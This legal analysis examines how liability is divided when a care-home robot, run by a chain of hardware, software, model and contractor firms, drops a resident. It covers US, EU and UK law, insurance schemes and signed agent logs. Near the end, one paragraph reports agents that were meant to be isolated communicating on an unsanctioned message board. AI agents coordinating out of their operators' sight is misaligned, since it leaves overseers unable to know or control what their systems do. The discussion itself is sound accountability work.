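English law has a similar rule. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson that an outside business provided. The UK Supreme Court held that the council could not delegate its duty to her. Lord Sumption explained that such duties protect people who are especially vulnerable or dependent, and he gave residents of care homes as a likely example.

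This is probably the resident's best claim against the home if an operator was careless. She does not have to find out who employed the operator, and the home cannot defend itself by showing that it chose a reputable contractor.

She still has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care in lifting her, which is difficult if no human was careless during the lift. A court could compare the robot with a competent carer, who would not let go of a resident after 20 seconds. Or it could require a careless person, in which case the home would owe her less if it used a robot than if it used an agency nurse. The first approach fits the purpose of the rule better, because the home took on the job of lifting her safely, whoever or whatever did it. But courts developed the rule for human contractors and may hesitate to extend it to robots.

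### A sapphire in a Big Mac

A well-known brand can also be liable for a business it does not own. In *Miller v. McDonald's Corp.* (1997), a customer bit into a heart-shaped sapphire in a Big Mac at a restaurant in Tigard, Oregon. The trial court dismissed her claim against McDonald's because a franchisee, 3K Restaurants, owned and ran the restaurant, but the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed and sent the case back for trial.

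The appeal court gave two reasons. McDonald's had detailed standards for how 3K prepared food, and it sent inspectors, so a jury could find that it had the right to control the work that went wrong. A jury could also find *apparent agency*, because the signs, uniforms and menu suggested that McDonald's ran the restaurant, and the customer had relied on McDonald's for the quality of her food.

Apparent agency resembles apparent authority, except that the outsider relies on a company's care rather than on a promise. The court in *Miller* took the rule from the second Restatement. Section 7.08 of the third Restatement is narrower and mainly covers wrongs an agent commits by dealing or communicating with someone, such as making a false statement with apparent authority. It would fit a case where a robot made a false statement about its safety record better than one where it dropped a resident.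 The reasoning in *Miller* is therefore more useful to the resident, at least in states that follow it.

If an operator's carelessness injured her, she could argue that the home presented his work as its own. The home's name was on the robot, and nobody had told her about the contractor. That ignorance weakens most of her other claims but strengthens this one. A notice that "staff from another company may guide this robot" would weaken the claim, so a home that discloses its suppliers could end up with less liability. Section 7.06 prevents the notice from protecting the home completely.

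Under apparent agency, she can hold liable only the company whose name she saw. The other ground in *Miller* could apply to a hidden company. If the orchestration company set out in a manual how the home's staff must carry out every lift, and its inspectors checked that they did, it might be liable for the staff's carelessness. Few software suppliers have that much control over a customer's employees.

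### Is the software a product?

American product liability does not usually require proof that the manufacturer was careless. Gabison and Xian explain that an injured person can claim against anyone in the supply chain. The claim can rest on a manufacturing defect, a design defect or inadequate warnings. For design defects, though, courts often compare the product with a feasible safer design, which makes the test similar to negligence. Here, an obvious safer design would be arms that keep their grip while holding a person, but her expert would still need to see the existing design to show what was wrong with it.

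A robot is a physical object, so its maker cannot deny that it is a product. The software companies have a better chance of arguing that their software is not. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide on bail was not a product under the state's law, because it was neither a tangible object nor sold commercially.

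A federal court in Florida took a different view of a commercial chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother blamed the chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also accused Google of helping to build Google's language model into the app, and the judge let her sue Google as a component manufacturer. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

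*Garcia* helps the resident because the 30-second wait is part of the program's design and does not express an idea. It could also help against a model laboratory, but only if the laboratory took a substantial part in fitting its model to the robot. A laboratory that only sold access to a general-purpose model would have a stronger defence.

Gabison and Xian suggest that AI agents resemble services more as they become more autonomous, and that a negligence rule may suit services better. This is unconvincing for a robot that lifts people, because the more independently a machine acts, the harder it is to trace an injury to a careless person, and strict liability was meant to address that difficulty. Gabison and Xian acknowledge that other scholars favor strict liability because AI systems are opaque.

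Injured people already sue both the company that used a robot and the one that made it. In 2025, for example, a former Tesla technician sued Tesla and the robot maker FANUC over an accident with a robot arm at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California.

### What AB 316 changes in California

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. The orchestration company therefore cannot defend itself against the resident's claim by arguing that its planner chose to wait.

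The company may still dispute causation, for instance by arguing that the arms would have relaxed anyway. It may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the fall. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can also present evidence that other people or companies share the fault.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law as a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law is more effective against a single company that blames its own machine than against a chain of companies that blame one another. It also gives the resident no new claim, so she still has to prove negligence or a defect.

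A court can sometimes treat a hidden supplier as an agent. FKKS discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against the supplier of employers' screening software, on the theory that the supplier was the employers' agent. Because the case concerns discrimination law, it is only an analogy for the injured resident's claim.

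### Who is a manufacturer under the new European rules?

Europe has gone further in adapting product liability to software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users, and frail people are entitled to expect that a lifting robot will not drop them.

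The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly makes software a product. According to its preamble, this includes software that runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The rules don't cover services as such, but a digital service can count as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. The directive's examples include a voice assistant that controls other devices.

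The robot's manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it added or allowed others to add. Under the old rules, it could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it had supplied the product. The new directive removes this defence for software, updates and connected services within the manufacturer's control, and for missing safety updates. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through someone else. If the manufacturer approved an update that introduced the 30-second wait a year after delivery, it could not use the later date as a defence.

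Approval is important here. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. Applied to the care home, the rules give these results:

| Company | Likely position | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Manufacturer of the robot | Whether it approved the planning software |
| Orchestration company | Manufacturer of a software component | Whether its software was itself defective |
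| Model laboratory | Manufacturer of a software component | Whether its model had any part in the fall |
| Contractor | Possibly the provider of a connected service | Whether help from a human operator counts as a digital service |
| Care home | User of the robot | Whether its name on the robot makes it a manufacturer |

The last doubt comes from the definition of "manufacturer", which includes anyone who presents themselves as one by putting their name on a product. According to the recitals published by Lexaris, an online collection of laws, this is because such a person seems to have taken part in production or to be assuming responsibility for it. In a 2022 case about a Philips coffee machine that another company had made, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the brand on the machine was enough under the old law.

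The home has two good answers. First, residents would probably take its name on the robot to show who was using it, as they would a hospital's name on a wheelchair. Second, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the maker had already placed this robot on the market. The home's position would be weaker if it had commissioned its own model of robot and sold it to other homes.

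### One month to name a supplier

A resident may not know who made the robot. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also sue the company that imported the robot or the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, the firm that stored and dispatched it can be liable.

If she cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one or the business that supplied it with the robot. A distributor that does not do so within one month becomes liable itself. If the orchestration company rents the robot to the home, it is probably a distributor of the body as well as the developer of the software, because it is a business supplying the robot for use. If she writes to it on 1 March, it has until 1 April to answer.

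This rule penalizes secrecy, but it leaves much of the chain hidden. The distributor only has to name one responsible company or its own supplier, so it need not mention the model laboratory or the contractor. If it names another distributor, she may have to write another letter and wait another month. The home probably uses the robot rather than distributing it, so the home may have no duty under this rule to tell her who rented the robot out.

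An injured person has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This gives her some protection when the company is hidden. But her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, even if she never found out whom to sue.

### Evidence that the companies hold

Once she has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant can also have to compile new documents from its records. The court may require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them.

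The court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage. This includes a product that lacks logging equipment the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

A robot that lets go of a person mid-lift is a strong candidate for the last of these. The maker could reply that the arms relaxed exactly as designed. But the preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, which can be called a malfunction without identifying the flaw in the glass.

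If a defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes the causal link too. If the case remains excessively difficult to prove, in particular because of technical complexity, the resident only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the court will presume it. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

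The disclosure rules cover defendants, so they do not require a contractor outside the case to hand over its logs. National procedure may let the injured person obtain them anyway, but if it doesn't, she has a reason to sue every company she can find. Each extra defendant makes the case longer and more expensive.

### Which losses count, and from when

The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data are used even partly for work. Compensation for pain depends on national law. The resident could claim for her hip, and for a diagnosed anxiety disorder if she became terrified of being lifted. The home could not use the directive to claim for the damaged robot.

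Victims cannot claim under the directive for pure financial loss or breaches of privacy, so it helps with only one of the four events at the care home, the fall. The visitor's $400 fee, the unpaid $2,000 mattress and the camera feed have to be handled under contract, agency or data protection law. Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims under national law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers disagree over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.

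The rules cover only products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). A robot that the maker supplied before then stays under the 1985 law, unless someone later modifies it so substantially, which a software update can do, that it counts as a new product. An orchestration company that updated the software of an old delivery robot so it could lift people would probably bring it under the new rules.

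All 27 member states have to adopt national laws by 9 December 2026, and several will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

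Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden's proposed law would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). A directive does not directly bind private companies, so a resident of a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its older law, which the courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

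The national laws will not be identical either. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed wording that might make the presumption for difficult cases easier to use. It is unclear whether the directive allows this, because it generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

### Dividing the $80,000

Suppose the resident proves that all three companies are responsible. The maker's 50% share is $40,000, the orchestration company's 30% is $24,000 and the home's 20% is $16,000. If the orchestration company is insolvent and each company owes only its own share, she recovers $40,000 + $16,000 = $56,000. Under *joint and several liability*, each company owes her the whole sum, so she can collect all $80,000 from the maker or the home.

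| Who cannot pay | Each owes only its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| The home | $64,000 | $80,000 |
| The orchestration company | $56,000 | $80,000 |
| The maker | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| The maker and the orchestration company | $16,000 | $80,000 |

The last row shows why defendants object to joint and several liability, since a home with a fifth of the responsibility would pay everything. When only the orchestration company is insolvent, the burden can be shared more fairly. If the maker and the home divide its unpaid $24,000 in proportion to their shares, the maker pays about $57,143 in total and the home about $22,857.

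The resident can no more collect from a company she cannot find than from one that cannot pay. In many American states, defendants can ask a jury to assign a share of the fault to someone who is not in court. The maker and the home could then blame an orchestration company she had never identified, and she would lose $24,000. Joint and several liability moves that loss to companies that chose their business partners and could have asked for insurance.

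American states differ on the rule. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and the driver 67% at fault for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was therefore about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

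In California, defendants in fault-based claims are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of compensation for pain. If $60,000 of the resident's loss is economic and $20,000 is for pain, she recovers the $60,000 plus 70% of the $20,000, or $74,000.

Companies that are liable under the EU directive are jointly and severally liable. The home may be liable only for negligence under national law, but she could still collect the full $80,000 from the maker, because a manufacturer cannot deduct the share of a third party that contributed to the damage. The maker could reduce its liability only if she had been at fault herself, and her contract with the home cannot limit her rights against the maker under the directive.

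A company that pays can normally seek contributions from the others. But a manufacturer can agree in advance not to recover from a small company that supplied defective software. If the orchestration company was small enough and had such an agreement, the maker would bear the orchestration company's $24,000 even if that company was solvent. Larger suppliers can protect themselves with indemnities, promises by one business to cover another's losses. FKKS notes that these contracts do not bind consumers, so they affect who pays in the end but not whom the resident can sue.

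### Can a robot be defective if every part works?

Gabison and Xian warn that systems of several AI agents create emergent risks that a single agent does not have. The resident's fall is a simple example. The arms relax after 20 seconds, and the planner waited 30. The combination would have been safe if the planner never waited longer than ten seconds, or if the arms had held on. Product liability might still apply, even though neither part seems defective on its own.

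Under the European test, a court can find the robot as a whole defective without finding a broken part, if the robot is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the robot. The preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. American courts reach a similar result where they allow a jury to infer a defect from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without one.

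The objection is stronger when the resident sues the supplier of a part. The directive makes a component manufacturer liable only if its component was defective, and the orchestration company can argue that its software waited exactly as the manual described. It can also avoid liability by proving that the problem came from the robot's design or the maker's instructions. The resident can reasonably reply that the planning software is a product too, and that anyone who writes software to control a pair of arms should expect the arms to affect its safety. If she loses that argument, only the robot's maker is liable under the directive, and she has no other manufacturer to claim against if it is insolvent.

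If the home bought the planning software separately and connected it to the robot without the maker's approval, the maker would not be responsible for the software as a component. It should still have designed the robot to cope with products that customers were likely to connect. If the change was substantial, the home might count as the manufacturer of the modified robot.

Some interactions may be impossible to discover in advance. Most member states allow a company to escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence would fail here, because somebody could have found the problem by making the robot hold a weight for half a minute. It might succeed for a fault that appeared only after months of updates from four suppliers, although Finland plans to keep excluding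 the defence. If the defence succeeded in another country, the resident would have to show that someone was careless or hope that her country had a compensation scheme, which the directive permits but does not require.

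## Should the law name one party to answer, or make the chain traceable?

If a robot drops a resident, she must work out which companies were behind it before she can decide whom to sue. Lawmakers can spare her that work by naming in advance the company that answers for the robot. Alternatively, they can require the companies to keep records that link each of the robot's acts to whoever caused or authorised it. Naming a company in advance has gone furthest for driverless cars, while most of the work on records concerns AI agents.

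### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself to have an *authorised self-driving entity* at all times. This company, or other legal person, is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive safely and legally. The minister's rules must aim to ensure that the entity has a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to do the job. It will usually be the manufacturer or developer that put the vehicle forward for authorisation, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

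A public register must name the entity, and an authorisation takes effect only once it appears there. Someone hit by a driverless car could therefore look up who answers for it without knowing who wrote its software.

The Act also allows for a second responsible company on trips where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. A *licensed operator* would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. If a British car passed a school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, as happened in Austin, the operator would have to explain the answer, and the self-driving entity would have to explain why the car moved after a single reply. One company could hold both roles, which would avoid disputes over the boundary between them.

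A minister can demand documents from either kind of company, or require it to produce a particular person for questioning. That person must have done paid work for the company "in whatever capacity", but needs no other connection with the United Kingdom. This would include a freelance remote assistant in the Philippines, though the company only has to take reasonable steps to produce them. The minister can also suspend an authorisation without the company's agreement if the vehicle commits a traffic offence.

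The scheme is not yet running. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on that statement closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government aims to have the full rules in place from the second half of 2027.

Companies can apply earlier for a separate permit to carry passengers, which in London also needs the local transport authority's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe. The committee heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill during a trip. A licensed operator would have to handle these problems, and a company's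 name on a register does not show that it can do so.

### The insurer pays first

In Britain, victims get compensation through an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, rather than through registration. Its first part, reproduced in UK Parliament's *Automated vehicles* (2022), makes the insurer liable when an insured vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame.

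Once a court, an arbitrator or an agreement has fixed the amount, the insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as a software supplier. If it recovers more than it paid out, the victim gets the difference.

A similar rule for care robots would serve the resident well. The robot's insurer would pay her $80,000 and then argue with the maker and the orchestration company about their timers. The insurer can afford engineers and, unlike the resident, will handle many such claims.

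The British rule has a gap that matters for robots with remote operators. It applies only when a vehicle is "driving itself", meaning that no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. If a remote worker were steering, the insurer could argue that the rule did not apply, and the victim would have to show that the worker was careless. At the care home, an operator may guide the arm for a few seconds during a lift. A law for robots should cover the whole lift, or the resident will have to prove who was moving the arm when she fell.

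### California's notices to driverless-car companies

California also deals with one company, but through the police and a regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer of the driving technology, as the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers.

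The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving could injure someone and marked the case as a priority. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a DMV spokesperson said this company was chosen because "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior." If the Austin incident had happened in California under these rules, the notice would have gone to Waymo, and the officer would not have needed to know whether the fault lay with the car, the remote agent or the question on the agent's screen.

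The DMV can then ask for video and for data on speed, braking and steering. Until April 2026 it could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It can now also cut the number of cars, limit their hours or area, or require a person on board. The state used its powers in November 2026 to order Waymo's cars off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

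An accountable company may still control the evidence against it. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and the robotaxi stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company, when showing its video of the crash, had paused it before the dragging. Knowing which company to ask did not guarantee the regulator a complete answer. A notice also does not compensate the person who was hurt.

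### Making a group of companies answer together

A driverless taxi usually has one dominant company, which makes it fairly easy to choose one party to answer. The care home's robot has no such company, so some scholars would hold all the parties involved responsible as a group.

David Vladeck, a law professor and former American consumer protection official, proposed *common enterprise liability* in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). If nobody can tell which company caused a driverless car's accident, a court could treat the companies that built the car as a single enterprise and hold each liable for the entire loss. Vladeck borrowed the idea from consumer fraud cases, where regulators pursue several companies that carry out one scheme and often share owners, offices and bank accounts. The car's suppliers may share only a contract, so a court would need a better reason to treat them as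 one.

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the European Union's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposes joint and several liability for companies that cooperate in supplying parts of a "commercial and technological unit". The victim would have to show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that creates liability, but not which part. A court would consider whether the companies marketed their parts together, how far the parts depended on each other technically, and how specific the combination was.

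The robot's body and its planning software would probably form a unit, since neither can lift a person without the other. The laundry firm would not be part of it. The model laboratory is harder to place, because the robot depends on the laboratory's model, but thousands of unrelated products may use the same one. The resident would have to identify only one member of the unit.

The expert group also distinguished a *frontend operator*, who decides to use a technology and benefits from it, from a *backend operator*, who keeps defining its features and supporting it. For technology that can cause serious harm in public spaces, the group would put strict liability on the operator with more control. In this example, the care home is the frontend operator and the orchestration company the backend operator. The proposal could make a company liable to a victim who has never dealt with it, though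 a dispute over who had more control could delay payment.

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, think that no single rule can work, because the risks differ. They propose three regimes:

| Regime | When it applies | Who pays | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent liability | A user delegates a task, and the software makes a wrongful decision that no programmer could foresee or explain | The user alone | An investor sues a broker for $23 million after a trading computer loses money |
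| Enterprise liability | People and software work so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions | The producer first, who then recovers shares from the others | Journalists using software to sort leaked documents accuse an innocent company |
| Fund liability | Interconnected programs cause damage together and neither of the other regimes applies | A fund that the industry pays for | Trading programs drive down American share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010 |

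Under enterprise liability, each company's share depends on how much it gained from the network and how much control it had. The fund, modeled on the American Superfund for pollution, would collect money according to market share. The regulator in charge could also order companies to make their systems safer, for example by slowing them down. After a flash crash, the fund would compensate investors only if the programs had broken a legal rule, so it would not cover losses from normal market swings.

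The fall at the care home does not fit this scheme neatly. The home delegated the lift to the robot, which suggests that the home alone should pay, but any engineer can explain the accident, because the two timers did not match. Enterprise liability also fails because the cause is traceable. On a literal reading, the fund fits best, because two programs caused the damage together. But Beckers and Teubner designed it for chance encounters between many companies' programs, and here the maker could pay. They would keep ordinary product liability, which may be the resident's real remedy.

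She would also need to know how the accident happened before she could tell which regime applied. A fund or insurer that paid her first and later worked out which regime applied would remove this problem.

Kolt suggests a simpler test, in which courts or legislators would choose who pays by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to repair it. The maker and the orchestration company could each have changed a timer, while the home could only have trained its assistant to use the lever. Kolt also warns against making liability depend on actual control, because a company could then escape it by supervising its software less.

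### Where the current proposals stand

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*, injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn.

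The bill would cover an orchestration company even if the victim had never dealt with it. A "developer" includes anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, according to a summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*. The orchestration company qualifies as a developer because it wrote software that makes decisions. Under the bill, it also could not argue that its software was not a product, as the supplier in the New Jersey bail case did.

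The bill would give the home more protection than it has now. A deployer counts as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*). Even then, the deployer can ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent (Mondaq, *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*). The resident could still sue the home under state law for failing to train its assistant, because the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

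The bill has been in committee since its introduction on 29 September 2025, according to BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

A federal law could also take claims away. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws and called for national legislation to override many of them. Neither step ended an injured person's claims under state law, and an executive order cannot repeal a state's negligence law. A new statute's effect on the orchestrator would depend on its wording. If it overrode only AI-specific laws, it could displace California's AB 316 but leave ordinary claims for negligence and defective products in place.

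The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have covered the orchestration company if its software counted as high-risk. A court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence to someone who had not yet sued, if that person had already asked for it and been refused. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a victim must sue a company before demanding its evidence. The withdrawn directive would also have let a court presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the system's output. EU lawmakers have not agreed on a replacement.

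The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. When it announced the project, the institute listed the division of responsibility along supply chains as one of the hard questions, so the project covers orchestrators. The project is meant to produce principles for courts and legislators. The resident could cite them once they are finished, but a judge would be free to ignore them.

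### What a traceable chain would record

None of these liability rules shows what happened inside the robot. Kolt argues that better "visibility" would let people spot problems with AI agents, intervene in time and check whether the safeguards work. Developers can make software record its own activity automatically, which is an advantage over human assistants. But outsiders know little about how the leading companies design and test their systems, and the companies themselves cannot fully explain how the models work.

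Kolt takes three tools from work by Alan Chan and colleagues. An *identifier* shows that an AI agent took part in something, much as a number plate identifies a car. *Real-time surveillance* tracks the agent's activity as it happens, and a *log* keeps a record of it. With an identifier, the laundry firm could see that the request for a blue blanket came from a certain company's software acting for the care home.

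An identifier does not show what the agent was allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a digitally signed record of the permission. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The proposed system has one credential for the user, one for the AI agent, and a third that links the two and states what the user has delegated. It builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. A mattress seller's software could check the third credential before accepting an order, and refuse if the price exceeded the agent's $500 limit.

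*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that such credentials still leave a "legal attribution gap". The credentials can show that an AI agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to give it. For example, a junior engineer with the right password could authorise purchases that the company never approved.

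The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would enter each AI system in a register and tie it to at least one identified legal person. Each system would carry machine-readable legal terms, which software would check as the system acted. Withdrawing the system's legal authority would act as a kill switch. The register would serve the same purpose as Britain's register of driverless vehicles, but for AI agents of every kind.

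Blycha and colleagues believe that companies will need something like this to use AI agents at scale. They also warn that without it, strict liability would make the risk unmanageable, even for insurers. That is probably too strong, because British law already makes motor insurers pay for accidents caused by self-driving vehicles without any record of this kind. Insurers spread risk over many customers, so they can cover it if they know roughly how often accidents happen, without tracing every decision. The proposal is also untested. It lists participants outside the framework among its limits, and a company that wants to stay hidden is likely to be one of them.

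Singapore has taken a lighter approach with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to restrict what AI agents can access, make particular people accountable for them, monitor them and tell users what the agents can do. It is voluntary, so it gives a victim no new claim against an orchestrator, but a court could still treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

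All these schemes assume that a company knows which systems it is running. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This shows that an operator may not know the extent of its own system.

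### The fall, as a record would show it

Suppose that the companies behind the care home's robot had to keep signed records, and that one task number followed each job from company to company. The record of the fall might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | Robot may help residents out of bed until noon, and may call an approved remote operator | Care home |
| 08:14:00 | Left arm not found, lift stopped, arms holding | Maker |
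| 08:14:00 | Remote operator requested, wait up to 30 seconds | Orchestration company |
| 08:14:02 | Request received and assigned to operator 31 | Contractor |
| 08:14:20 | No new command for 20 seconds, arms relaxed | Maker |
| 08:14:25 | Operator's answer sent | Contractor |

The resident could learn from these six lines which companies she needs to investigate, including three she had never heard of. The lines also show that the operator answered within the time he was given, so she has no obvious reason to sue his employer. Most importantly, they show that one company's software let go while another's was still waiting. If a complete record showed that the language model was not used during the lift, she could leave the laboratory out of the case as well.

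The record does not show why the maker chose 20 seconds, or whether it warned the orchestration company. It also omits that nobody showed the care assistant the lever, so the home looks blameless. For those facts she would need manuals, emails and the care assistant's own account. A log of events can lead people to blame whoever acted last rather than those who made decisions months earlier.

A signature proves who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but the entry may have been wrong from the start. If the maker's clock were ten seconds fast, the record would put the release at 08:14:30. It would then look as if the operator's answer had made the robot drop her.

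A company may also fail to keep a record, or refuse to share it. The EU expert group sensibly proposed a duty to build logging into technology where appropriate. If information was missing or a company withheld it, the court would presume the facts it should have proved, unless the company showed otherwise. The orchestration company would then gain nothing by deleting its 08:14:00 entry.

### If the named company cannot pay, or was not at fault

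A named company could be a shell with no money. Britain tries to prevent this by requiring sound finances at the start, but companies can fail later. A schedule to the 2024 Act sets out a procedure for when a self-driving entity no longer exists (UK Parliament (2024), under enforcement). That procedure concerns the vehicle's authorisation, so an injured person still depends on the insurance.

Compulsory insurance for care robots need not be expensive if accidents are rare. If 1,000 robots caused two falls a year costing $80,000 each, the average annual cost would be $160 per robot, before the insurer's expenses and profit. Insurers may charge far more at first, because they have no accident history, and they might refuse to cover robots that lift people. An industry fund could provide cover for a few years, but careful companies would help pay for careless ones unless contributions reflected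 each company's safety record.

The opposite complaint is that a solvent company pays for other people's mistakes. The usual reply is that the company can recover from the others through contribution claims, as the British insurer can from a software supplier. These claims work only if the company can prove what the others did, so records may matter more to it than to the victim, who has already been paid. The named company can also write a logging duty into its contracts before the robot enters service, which the resident lacks the bargaining power to do.

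### Privacy, trade secrets and who bears the risk

A full log of a care robot's day would show when a resident woke, when she used the bathroom and what she said to her daughter. It might also reveal how the orchestration company's planner works. Real-time surveillance, the most intrusive of Kolt's tools, would let another company see into her room.

Much of this risk comes from recording too much. The six entries above contain no picture of the resident and very little about the software, yet they are enough to explain the fall. If a case needs video, the companies could keep it encrypted and release only the relevant minutes to a court or an independent expert. Britain's Act takes a related precaution with driverless vehicles. Rules made under it may require companies to share information with public authorities or businesses such as insurers, but must state the purpose.

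Even with sealed access, stored data can leak. The companies would have to keep some records for at least three years, because a victim in the EU normally has that long to sue. That is a good reason to keep a short log for years and delete most of the video within days.

Disclosure could also harm the people it is meant to help. Besides weakening a claim like the one in *Miller*, a notice might let a company argue that the resident accepted the risk once she knew about the operator. Singapore's framework gives end users some responsibility too, which is reasonable for trained office workers but not for a care-home resident who needs help to get out of bed.

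Legislators can prevent this by ensuring that disclosure does not reduce liability. Under the British insurance rule, a policy cannot exclude the insurer's liability to an injured stranger. The AI LEAD Act would similarly make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's or deployer's liability. With such protection, a home could tell residents about its suppliers without asking them to take on more of the risk.

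### What the resident would get

The table applies each remedy to the fall as if it covered care robots.

| Remedy | Whom she could claim against | What she would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| British register | Nobody new, but she could look up the responsible company | Everything that existing law requires |
| British insurance rule | The robot's insurer | That the robot caused the fall while acting by itself, and what she lost |
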